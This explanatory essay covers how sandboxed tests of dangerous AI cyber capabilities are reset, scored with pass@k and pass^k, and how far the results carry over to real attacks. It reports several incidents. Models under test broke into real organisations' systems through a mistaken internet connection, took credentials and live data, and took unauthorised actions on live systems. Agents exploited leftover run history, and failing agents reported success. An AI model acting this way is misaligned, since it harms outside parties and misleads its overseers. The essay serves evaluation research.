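# Resets, retries and the missing cost of failure in sandboxed tests of dangerous AI capabilities

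## How a sandboxed capability test works and why it is reset

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm. Testers have studied breaking into computer networks most, but they also test whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons. AI companies and government institutes run many of these tests before a model's release. When a test requires the model to act rather than just answer questions, they usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model can work without touching real systems. After each attempt, the testers delete the environment and start the next attempt from a fresh copy. An attacker can rarely if ever reset a real target this way, so it is an open question how far sandbox scores carry over to the real world.

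### From threat model to task

Companies use the results when deciding what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the usual process, in which a company names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without extra safeguards, then tests each new model for them. Two such thresholds for cyber attacks recur in the companies' policies, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A model crosses one if it lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out an entire attack without human help.

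Testers cannot measure either threshold directly, so they start with a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. The Frontier Model Forum recommends listing the steps in order, stating the tools, skills and resources the attack requires, and looking for bottlenecks, which are the steps that stop most attackers and where a model's help would matter most.

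Suppose the threat model concerns a criminal with little training who wants a company's payroll records. The criminal has to find a way in, take over an employee's account, reach the database and copy it. If experts think most such people fail to take over the account, the testers can build a task around that step, with a made-up company, a login page, the name of one employee and a guessable password. The page can also follow a common rule that locks the account after five wrong passwords.

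Small tasks of this sort are often capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, self-contained security puzzles that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. Larger ones use a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines in which an attack needs many linked steps. The range that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Ranges are used because puzzles miss some of the difficulties of a longer attack. *CyScenarioBench*, from the security firm Irregular, argues that short tasks leave no room for errors to accumulate or for a plan to reach a dead end, and that models that do well on single tasks often fail when they have to carry out several in sequence.

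### One run from start to finish

A run is one complete try at a task, from a clean starting state to success, failure or the end of the budget. The system being tested is an agent. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), defines an agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously, using tools and repeatedly choosing its own next step. A language model needs surrounding software to do this, so every test of an agent tests the model and that software together, as the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

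UK AISI publishes Inspect, a widely used program for such tests. The manual page *Sandboxing* shows how Inspect would set up something like the login task. Inspect first loads machine images, which are stored copies of a computer's files and settings. From an image, it can start a container, a lightweight simulated computer. The agent works in one container. A second, named "victim" in the manual, would hold the login page, and Inspect copies the flag into it. An internal network can connect the two containers without giving either access to the internet.

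The agent then receives its goal in ordinary language and a set of tools, typically a command line and a way to run Python code. The model stays outside the sandbox, a separation that UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents as a security measure. Inspect takes each command the model requests, runs it inside the sandbox and returns the output. In the login task, the agent submits a password, receives the page's refusal as text and decides what to do next.

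This loop could go on indefinitely, so testers cap the number of exchanges or set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may process and produce in one run. In its 2026 tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for the easier puzzles, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for the ranges.

When the run stops, a scoring program checks the result. If the task has a flag, the program compares the agent's answer with the correct string. For tasks without a flag, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the program checks whether the booking exists in the database. On a range, scoring can also give credit for partial progress. *How Inference Compute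 Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that *The Last Ones* groups its steps into nine milestones, so a run that stalls halfway still gets a score.

Inspect then deletes the containers and their networks, and the next run starts from the stored image. This reset replaces the whole environment, including the login page, with an identical copy in its starting state, so nothing done in an earlier run has any effect. Because each run gets its own copy, runs can also take place at the same time. By default, Inspect allows two simultaneous Docker sandboxes per processor, or 64 on a 32-processor machine.

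A single run is weak evidence of what a model can do, because the same model behaves differently from one try to the next. METR (2024), an independent evaluation organisation, described the basic procedure, in which testers run each task a suitable number of times with a suitable token budget, score every run and combine the scores. They can, for example, average the scores or calculate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the choice affects what the final figure means.

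### Three ways to try again

A retry is any further try after a failure, and the word covers three quite different events at the login page.

After a wrong password, the agent can try another within the same run, but the sandbox keeps the effects of each failure. The page counts failed attempts and locks the account after the fifth, leaving the agent to spend the rest of its budget facing a locked account. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) use a page with such a lockout as their example of a target that retains the effects of earlier actions. They found that agents solved more puzzles when they had more rounds per run, but they also point out that an agent facing this kind of target cannot return to an earlier state, even if its path has turned out to be a poor one. The sandbox enforces a lockout only if its builders programmed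 one.

Or the testers can start a new run, which resets the failure counter to zero and gives the agent five more guesses. Ten runs allow fifty guesses at an account that would allow only five outside the sandbox. The agent may waste some of them by repeating obvious passwords, because each run begins with an empty memory in the procedure that Wei and colleagues set out. But in one of their set-ups, the model reads the record of its latest failed run and rewrites the instructions for the next, so it can learn from a failure without staying locked out.

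The attacker's remaining option is to leave the locked account alone and target a second employee or another company. This resets nothing, because the first account stays locked and the failed logins stay in the company's records. The new target also has its own password and perhaps its own rules. Wei and colleagues put a supply of identical targets in the same class as a target that the attacker can reset, which seems right for true duplicates, such as copies of a downloaded program. Two companies are not duplicates, so although an attacker who fails at one can still try the other, the second attempt does not raise the odds of ever getting into the first.

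Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a 2026 incident in which a model could not reach its fictional target in a CTF and moved on to scan roughly 9,000 others, because the sandbox had an internet connection by mistake. The model broke into one company's application but still could not reach its original target.

### Why testers reset

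One reason for resetting is statistical. Repeated runs reduce uncertainty only if they are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next. If an agent gets past the login page half the time, ten independent runs estimate that rate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. But suppose the first run locks the account, so that the other nine fail automatically, or leaves the password in a file, so that they all succeed. The ten results then carry no more information than one, and the standard error is 50 points. Anthropic encountered the second problem in its own tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier runs. The company advises starting every run from a clean environment.

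Even deleting the container does not fully reset the test if the agent can write to the computer that hosts it. UK AISI warns in its documentation that such an agent could rewrite the configuration file and give later runs more privileges than the testers intended. Inspect blocks this access unless someone deliberately allows it.

Comparing models also requires identical starting conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that machine configuration alone changed scores on a programming benchmark by 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-equipped set-ups. The top models on such rankings are often only a few points apart. Testers who do not control the environment can also lose most of their data. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes ten runs of Claude Opus 4.5 on a practice network that its researchers reached over a remote connection.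 Eight ended early because the connection dropped or a tool hung, and the researchers moved to infrastructure they could fully control.

Automated resets also make large numbers of runs affordable, because starting a container from an image takes no human labour. When Anthropic checked its past cyber tests for unintended internet access, it had 141,006 runs to review, too many for someone to have restored a machine by hand before each one.

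Testers use a sandbox for safety, but it also makes the reset possible, since they can only restore what they own. UK AISI's sandboxing protocol divides isolation into three parts: which tools the model may use, whether it can affect the host computer, and what it can reach over a network. The third part failed in the 2026 incidents. Anthropic found six runs in which Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations while working on CTFs. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, and they mostly took what they found to be part of the exercise. In the worst case, they extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, which no reset could undo. Some testers give the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had such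 access and took unauthorised actions on live systems.

Some of these aims are hard to reconcile with realism. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to make results comparable and control costs, but also to match real conditions of use as far as practical. In a break-in test, matching real conditions would mean using a target that nobody can restore.

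### What drops out of the test

If the same login page were on the internet, protecting a real employee's account, the first difference would be that an attacker had to supply the resources for each attempt. An attacker needs a machine, a connection and often various accounts before the first guess, and may lose them after a bad one. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents ran into this by accident. To publish a malicious software package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It could not find a free number or raise the money for a paid one, and was able to continue only when it found an email provider that would let it register. A sandbox normally supplies whatever the task requires, and supplies it again after every failure. The testers do pay for tokens, but this is a charge for computation, so a mistake costs no more than a sensible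 step of the same length.

Sandboxed tests also lack lasting effects. A real account stays locked until somebody unlocks it, and its owner may choose a stronger password afterwards. Test designers can reproduce both effects within a run, but the reset erases them before the next one.

A real company may also respond to an attack. Five failed logins can trigger an alert, and a person or a program can then block the attacker or look for other signs of intrusion. The ranges that UK AISI used to test Claude Mythos Preview had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the tests did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. Irregular does build monitoring tools that react and simulated employees of varying wariness, but it concedes that no simulation fully reproduces the defences and people of a working organisation.

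Finally, UK AISI says that attacks of the kind ranges imitate take human experts many hours, days or weeks. Over that time, passwords expire, administrators install updates and staff notice unusual activity. A token budget limits how much the model reads and writes, not how long an operation lasts. In a sandbox with no simulated staff, the company behind the login page does nothing between guesses.

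Testers can restore any of these without the others. If they count only the first run, the lockout is final again, but still nobody reads the log. An added alarm affects the agent only once a person or rule acts on it.

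## What pass@k measures and what it hides

Suppose testers run the login task ten times, resetting the page before each run, and the agent gets into the account three times. They can report a 30% success rate. From the same runs they can also report 92%, the estimated chance of getting in at least once in five tries, or 7%, the estimated chance of getting in on both of two tries. All three figures are legitimate, but a reader who sees only one could badly misjudge the agent.

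### How testers calculate the scores

The 30% is pass@1, the probability that a single run succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read as "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. The two are equal when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

Testers usually estimate pass@k with a formula that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out. They carry out n runs, count c successes, and work out how often a random selection of k of those runs would include a success:

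pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. The login task had seven failures in ten runs. Ten runs contain 45 possible pairs, and 21 of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. They contain 252 possible sets of five, and 21 of those sets contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%.

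The formula for pass^k counts the selections that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Three of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/45, or about 7%. For a suite of tasks, testers score each task and average the results.

Chen and colleagues show that it is biased to estimate pass@5 by subtracting the fifth power of the observed failure rate from 1. With a 70% failure rate, this method gives 83% instead of 92%. Its estimates are too low on average, because an unlucky set of ten runs lowers the result more than an equally lucky set raises it. Their own formula is right on average but can still mislead in a particular case. Only seven of the ten login runs failed, so any eight of them must include a success, and the formula puts pass@8 at 100%. Three successes in ten runs don't prove that eight tries will always be enough.

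Which score matters depends on who is trying and what happens when they fail. Pass@k is the relevant score for a criminal who needs only one way into the payroll system and can start again at will. A company that wants an agent to process every refund correctly needs pass^k, as does a defender who has to stop every attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the model's release, includes a set of tests in which an attacker gets n attempts to talk the model into giving unsafe help, and the model passes only if it resists every time. Its score is therefore 100% minus the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once.

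### The same average from very different results

If a model always solves half the tasks in a suite and never solves the other half, its pass@1 is 50%, and pass@k and pass^k stay at 50% however large k gets. Pass@1 is also 50% if the model solves every task half the time, but then the chance of ten failures in a row on any task is 1 in 1,024, so pass@10 is 99.9%, while pass^10 is 0.1%.

The same ambiguity applies to a single real target. A 50% estimate of an agent's chance of breaking into a certain company might mean that the agent needs some luck, in which case a second try would help a lot. It could also mean that half of all such companies have a weakness the agent can use, and nobody knows whether this one does. If it doesn't, the agent will keep failing however many times it tries.

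Real models differ in this way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to a program. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and works on a simulated company database, which software then checks for wrong, missing or unwanted changes. The tasks aren't dangerous, but the researchers ran each one 20 times from a reset database, enough to separate luck from ability. They tested 18 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI.

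| | Kimi K3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 57.4% | 58.3% |
| pass@20 | 93.9% | 71.0% |
| pass^20 | 17.6% | 46.9% |
| Tasks that failed in all 20 runs | 31 | 147 |
| Tasks that succeeded in all 20 runs | 68 | 231 |

The two models perform about equally on a single run, since the gap of one percentage point is well within the margin of error. With 20 runs, Kimi K3 gains 37 points and GPT-6 Astra only 13. Astra either always succeeded or always failed on 378 of the 507 tasks, so extra runs made no difference to its results on about three-quarters of the benchmark. Kimi K3's results were that consistent on only 99 tasks. If these tasks had been break-ins and testers had reported only pass@20, Kimi K3 would have looked much more dangerous than Astra, even though an attacker with one chance would have had no reason to prefer it.

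The pass^20 figures are slightly high because Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power instead of using the standard formula. A task that succeeded 19 times out of 20 therefore contributes 36% rather than zero. They chose this method because the standard formula doesn't distinguish between models that rarely or never succeed on all 20 attempts at a task. Under the standard formula, pass^20 is the share of tasks that succeeded every time, which is 13.4% for Kimi K3 and 45.6% for Astra. The gap between the two models is barely different under the two methods.

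Tests of attack skills show a similar gap between a model's average and its best result. CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, has ten scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 59% of runs on average and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If the scenarios carry equal weight, its success rate in those nine was about 66%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 27% and, according to OpenAI, solved six scenarios at least once, which works out at 45% in those six. Astra therefore solved more scenarios and was more reliable in the ones it solved. Neither the average nor the number of scenarios solved is enough on its own to separate these two improvements.

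"Nine of ten" is also hard to interpret because Irregular's article omits the number of runs per scenario. A scenario with a 10% success rate would probably count as unsolved after three runs but solved after thirty.

### A score designed for code

The practice of counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts works comes from research on programming. Kulal and others used it in a 2019 paper, and Chen and colleagues adopted it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem. Unit tests are short automatic checks that a program gives the right output. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and only one had to pass the tests.

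Retries make sense in this setting because a program that fails its tests does no harm, and the tests identify one that works with almost no effort. Chen and colleagues also measured performance without using the tests to choose a program. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to select from 100 attempts. When they instead submitted the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Choosing without the tests therefore kept only about a sixth of the gain from 100 attempts.

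*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* also found that the best "temperature", a setting that controls how varied a model's output is, depends on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best value was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. More varied output means more bad attempts, but also a better chance that at least one is right. Testers who tune an agent for a high pass@k and then calculate pass@1 from the same runs may therefore underestimate what it could do for someone who has only one try.

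Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. On one set of programming problems, a small model solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in published software, an open-weight model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model also cost less in total than single attempts with GPT-4o ($10.80 against $39) and fixed more of the faults (29.6% against 24%). For dangerous capabilities, this means a weaker model can sometimes substitute for a stronger one, provided its user can tolerate the failed attempts.

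The SWE-bench figures also show why nobody can calculate pass@k for a whole suite from its average pass@1. If every fault had given the DeepSeek model a 15.9% chance, five attempts would have fixed 58% of them. The real figure after five was 29.6%, and it took 250 attempts to get close to 58%. The average concealed some faults that the model fixed easily and many that it almost never fixed. Brown and colleagues found that results on most suites follow a curve of the form

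pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Under this curve each further attempt adds less than the one before once k is large, since the remaining tasks are the hard ones, but the score can keep creeping up over thousands of attempts.

In principle, pass@k can keep rising as k grows. Brown and colleagues point out that a model giving every possible text some probability, however tiny, would solve everything with unlimited attempts. A pass@k score therefore means little unless k is stated and is a number of attempts that somebody might really make.

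Pass^k came later, when researchers began to test agents that deal with customers. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had agents handle returns, exchanges and flight changes for simulated customers. They argued that pass@k suits finding solutions, where one good answer is enough, whereas customer service requires an agent that gets the same request right every time. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shopping tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so here too the average combined easy and hard tasks.

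Pass@k can also stay high when an agent becomes much less reliable. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran each task three times and, in a further experiment, deliberately made some of the agents' tools return errors. Pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of the three runs, stayed fairly stable, but pass^3, the share solved in all three, fell by as much as 24 percentage points. Such faults are common in real networks, and a test that reports only the best of several runs may barely show their effect.

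### What has to hold outside the sandbox

Anyone who uses pass@k to forecast a real operation has to assume that the runs are independent, that failures have no consequences, and that the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked.

Resets make the runs independent, unlike repeated attempts on one real system. Wei and colleagues therefore allow only one run (k = 1) against targets that keep the effects of earlier attempts. A score based on ten runs with no shared memory can also be too low, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the tenth try than on the first.

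The formula has a built-in assumption that failures have no consequences, since a task gets the same credit whether the agent succeeds in all of the selected runs or just one. A task with a 5% success rate takes an average of 19 failures before the first success, and none of the 19 affects the score. In Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs across 12 models and found that 43% had left unwanted changes in the database, such as a duplicate record or an edit to somebody else's record. The reset removed these changes before the next run, but outside a sandbox they would remain and affect the business. Some failures, such as those that get an attacker thrown out of a system, would also rule out another attempt.

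Recognising success is easy in a capture-the-flag task, because the agent either has the hidden string or doesn't. Wei and colleagues argue that the same is true of much real hacking, where an attacker who has gained access or decrypted a file can usually see it at once. That seems right for logging in, but it is less clear for longer operations, in which an attacker might copy the wrong database, or an outdated one, without noticing.

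An agent's own report of success is a poor substitute for a check. In 85% of the failed Thinkingbox runs, the agent ended the conversation as if it had finished the job. Brown and colleagues also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones on mathematics problems. With 10,000 attempts per problem, a small model produced at least one correct answer for 98.4% of the problems, but when the researchers chose the final answer by majority vote or with a second model trained to rate answers, they got at most 41.4% right.

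Even the testers' own checks can be wrong. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether models can find vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages' code. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public scoring program could not reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw, so the company had another agent audit the runs instead.

### More runs or longer runs

Pass@k records only whether each run succeeded, so it can't show whether an agent failed because it was unlucky or because it ran out of time. To separate these causes, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposes PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds when each run allows at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c is the number of successes among n runs limited to T rounds.

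The two limits matter for different reasons. Suppose an agent has to find the nationality of a film's director by searching a small collection of texts. It must first search for the film to get the director's name, then search for the director. If each run allows only one search, the agent can't look up the answer even in a thousand runs, because each run starts without the name that the previous one found. It could still guess. An attack has the same structure when the database password is stored in an account that the agent has to break into first.

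To find out which limit is holding an agent back, testers can compare the gain from doubling the number of runs with the gain from adding one more round:

gain from more runs = PASS@(2k,T) − PASS@(k,T)

gain from a longer run = PASS@(k,T+1) − PASS@(k,T)

Zhai and colleagues applied the score to a small language model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They gave each version 64 runs per question at several values of T. On 100 questions that required one search to build on another, the two versions scored almost the same with a single run. With 64 runs of up to five rounds each, the original model answered 77 questions correctly at least once and the trained model 81. The researchers conclude that training gave the agent new abilities, whereas earlier work on mathematics had found that it only made a model more consistent.

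Their numbers only weakly support that. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The method is useful even if this result doesn't hold up. A capability test that reports PASS@(1,T) shows what an agent can do without a reset, and any further rise as k grows comes from starting again.

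Rounds within a run may still do harm. In this experiment, a search changed nothing in the collection of texts, and the same search always returned the same passages. But on the login page or a monitored network, one round can spoil all the later ones. PASS@(k,T) limits the amount of interaction but does not penalize it.

### Which k developers report

Developers and government institutes have never agreed on a value for k. Wei and colleagues compiled the values used in attack tests up to early 2025. The UK and US AI safety institutes used 10 in their joint 2024 report on OpenAI's o1. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 30, and OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini used 12, estimated from 16 runs. Academic benchmarks tended to use lower values, such as 3 for Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from hacking competitions.

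These choices can determine how alarming a result looks. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt would score 27% at k = 3, 65% at k = 10, 72% at k = 12 and 96% at k = 30. A large k can still be reasonable when a safety test aims to show that a model can't do something, because 30 failed attempts are stronger evidence than one. But it is misleading to read the same score as the chance that an attack would work.

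More recent reports often give the average over single runs. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives UK AISI's average pass rates on its expert-level puzzles as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has reported pass@1 on a 35-task subset of Cybench. *Cybench*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's results, lists 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, with 30 runs per task for the first three models and 10 for Mythos Preview. Every run succeeded for the two models at 100%, so their pass@k scores would also be 100%.

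OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra mixes several conventions for reporting scores. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, gives the first-attempt figures as 88.0% and 55.9%. With three more attempts, Astra solved 93% of the tasks it had missed on its first, while Sol solved only 29% of those it had missed. So Astra's first-attempt failures were mostly bad luck, whereas most of Sol's were on tasks it couldn't solve in four attempts.

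For ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, OpenAI pools the results of five attempts. The model gets full credit for a flaw if any attempt takes complete control of the program. Otherwise, the score counts every intermediate step that at least one attempt reached, out of a possible 16. This is more generous than pass@5, because a model can get credit for steps it never combined in a single attempt. Astra scored 100% on this measure.

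On ExploitGym, a larger test of turning known flaws into working attacks, the company instead plots the success rate against the number of tokens the model produced. It also counts tokens for SRE-Bench, where the pass@4 total includes all four attempts.

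## When a real attacker can also start again

A pass@k score is based on the assumption that every run starts from the same conditions. How much resets distort the score depends on the attacker's target. An online login page that locks the account after five wrong passwords breaks that assumption, but some real targets satisfy it. For example, a criminal who has stolen a file of hashes, the scrambled form in which computers store passwords, can test guesses on a private machine for as long as the money lasts, and wrong guesses don't change the file.

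### Stateful and non-stateful targets

Wei and colleagues call a target like the locking login page stateful, because earlier actions affect how it behaves later and the attacker cannot reverse its state. Another of their examples is a website that blocks an attacker's address after an SQL injection, in which the attacker enters database commands where the site expects ordinary text. Targets that the attacker can reset or duplicate, such as a file of hashes or a program on the attacker's own machine, are non-stateful.

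One of their examples, QakBot, is harder to classify. This malware guesses passwords for network services, and they treat an agent imitating it as working in non-stateful conditions because it can easily reset and try something else. But a network service may count failed guesses and lock the account, which makes the conditions stateful, so the name of a technique is not enough to classify the target.

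The distinction determines how they score an agent. They describe it as a program with two nested loops. The inner loop is a single run of up to N rounds, and the outer loop starts up to k such runs. With N at 20 and k at 10, the agent gets up to 200 rounds in total, but no more than 20 in one continuous attempt.

A second pass through the outer loop requires the target to be in its starting state, so Wei and colleagues use pass@1 for stateful targets and pass@k for the rest. An agent limited to one run still gets all its rounds, but the effects of earlier rounds carry over into later ones.

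### What resets were worth in one experiment

To find out how much an attacker could gain in each setting, the researchers gave an agent a budget of eight hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models. That cost less than $36 at Amazon's rental prices. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and had no help from people or stronger models.

The researchers used three sets of capture-the-flag tasks: Cybench; 200 tasks from New York University's annual competition; and InterCode CTF, which comes from a contest for high school students. They used InterCode CTF for the budget comparison. They removed 10 broken tasks from its 100, then kept 54 for practice and 36 for the test.

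They tried five ways of improving the agent. One gave it more runs, and another gave it more rounds per run. A third let the model rewrite its instructions after each failed run. The last two used the practice tasks before the attack. One retrained the model on its own successful runs, and the other had the model redesign the agent's workflow, meaning the order in which the agent plans, reasons and uses tools.

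Running more attempts and rewriting the instructions both work only if the attacker can reset the target. The other three methods also work when the attacker has only one chance. The paper's counts of failed tasks show how much difference this made.

| Change to the agent | Needs a reset | Test tasks unsolved, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run of 20 rounds) | No | 16.2 |
| 30 rounds | No | 15.1 |
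| Retraining on its own successes | No | 16.8 |
| Redesigned workflow | No | 13.2 |
| Ten runs | Yes | 7.0 |
| Ten runs with rewritten instructions | Yes | 6.7 |

The paper puts the unchanged agent at 16.2 failures in one place and 15.1 in another, so differences of about one task mean little. On a single run, only the redesigned workflow clearly helped. Wei and colleagues report that retraining improved the model, but these counts show no gain. Extra rounds stopped helping at 40 rounds, partly because the agent tended to get stuck. In one run of 60 rounds, it repeated the same message from the fifth round to the end.

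With resets, the best method raised the share of tasks the agent solved from 58% to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Wei and colleagues rank rewriting the instructions as the most dangerous of the five methods and argue that ordinary pass@k understates the threat because it leaves out this kind of learning. Their data support this, but the effect is small, and most of the gain came from being able to start again. After five tries, rewriting left 8.0 tasks unsolved and plain repetition left 8.9. After ten, the gap was 0.3 tasks.

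The percentages are out of date. In an average run of 20 rounds, this agent failed 37 of Cybench's 40 tasks, whereas two of Anthropic's 2026 models succeeded in every run on a 35-task subset. Retries can't raise the score of a model that always succeeds, so it would be a mistake to add 40% to a current model's score.

The design of the experiment has aged better. It separates what an attacker can do before an attack from what an attacker can do during one, and counts both against the same eight-hour compute budget. An attacker with one chance has to use that budget on preparation. Retraining alone took 7.1 of the eight hours, while the same budget would have allowed 33 plain runs. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing stateful and non-stateful targets separately, and they ask testers to keep raising k and N until the score stops improving.

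### Practising on a private copy

Many real operations don't fit neatly into either the stateful or the non-stateful category. Wei and colleagues themselves point out that an attacker can study a victim's systems, imitate them and practise on the imitation. The attacker can reset the imitation after a failed attempt, even though the victim's own systems are stateful.

ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026), the test based on known Chrome flaws, works this way. The agent gets the program's source code and can alter, rebuild and debug it freely. To be graded, it submits its attack to a separate, untouched copy, and it can do this any number of times without losing credit for earlier progress.

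Free retries are realistic when the task is to build an attack on Chrome. Chrome's code is public, so a real attacker can also download it and fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. The retries would distort the result only if someone read the score as the chance that the first attempt on a victim's computer would work.

Even a single run can contain many failures of this sort. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tests attacks on the core of an operating system and gives each agent one session per task. Within that session, the agent can compile an attack, run it, study the crash and revise it as often as its budget allows. A pass@1 score from such a test therefore counts a session as a success even if many attacks failed before one worked.

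Practice also makes the attack itself more reliable. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic report (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), notes that reliability is valuable because an attacker may be able to use an exploit only once. It describes a Chrome flaw for which the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Claude Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. In a case like this, an attacker with unlimited retries on a copy of the target can develop an exploit that will rarely fail on the first attempt against the victim.

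An agent may practise an attack on a copy without a tester setting one up. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on an up-to-date mobile device, the model found a flaw that let an app change text messages it only had permission to read. The model tried the attack on message databases of its own before using it on the target message.

An attacker who rehearses on a copy of the software may still know little about the victim's passwords, settings and staff. Even small differences between the copy and the real target can matter. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on five versions of a simulated company network and tested them on a sixth. The agents had to find a particular server and copy its data out. The versions differed only in their network addresses, but that change alone made some of the trained agents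 fail.

Agents built on a general language model had the highest success rate on the sixth network, although they sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions. An attacker who uses such a model probably needs a less exact copy of the target network. But the simulation had no defenders blocking the agents, so it tested only whether their skills transferred to a network with a different address layout.

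### Other victims, new identities and expired locks

An attacker who doesn't care which company pays can retry by attacking another one. If an attack has a 5% chance of working at each of 50 companies, and the results are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is 92%. The chance of getting into a particular company, such as one whose payroll records the attacker wants, is still 5%.

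Independence is a strong assumption. If all 50 companies run the same program, and the attack either works on that program or doesn't, the 50 attempts amount to one, and the chance of getting into at least one company is still 5%. The attacker gains more from trying companies that differ, because one of them may be weaker.

The attacker can also learn from one victim to the next. Ondřej and colleagues suggest that agents trained to adapt quickly would suit a campaign against many related victims with only a short time inside each. But in their test, the agents practised for 150 episodes on the new network, with a reset after each, before the scored episodes began. No victim would offer that practice, so a real campaign would have to get it from earlier victims and would leave evidence at each of them.

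Returning under a new identity is only a partial reset, because it undoes only the consequences that the defender has tied to the old identity. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that links related requests across sessions and becomes more likely to flag them as they accumulate, even when the attacker changes user ID. The defender may also have fixed the weakness after the first attempt, and the fix applies to everyone.

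Sometimes the target recovers by itself. Many login pages unlock an account after a set period, and companies eventually delete old logs. An attacker who waits gets back at least part of the starting position but loses time.

### Learning without resets

Reinforcement learning researchers faced this problem earlier, when they trained robots. A simulated robot can start again after every attempt, but when a real one knocks an object off the table, somebody has to pick it up. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that the usual training methods assume thousands or millions of fresh starts, which hides the work those starts require.

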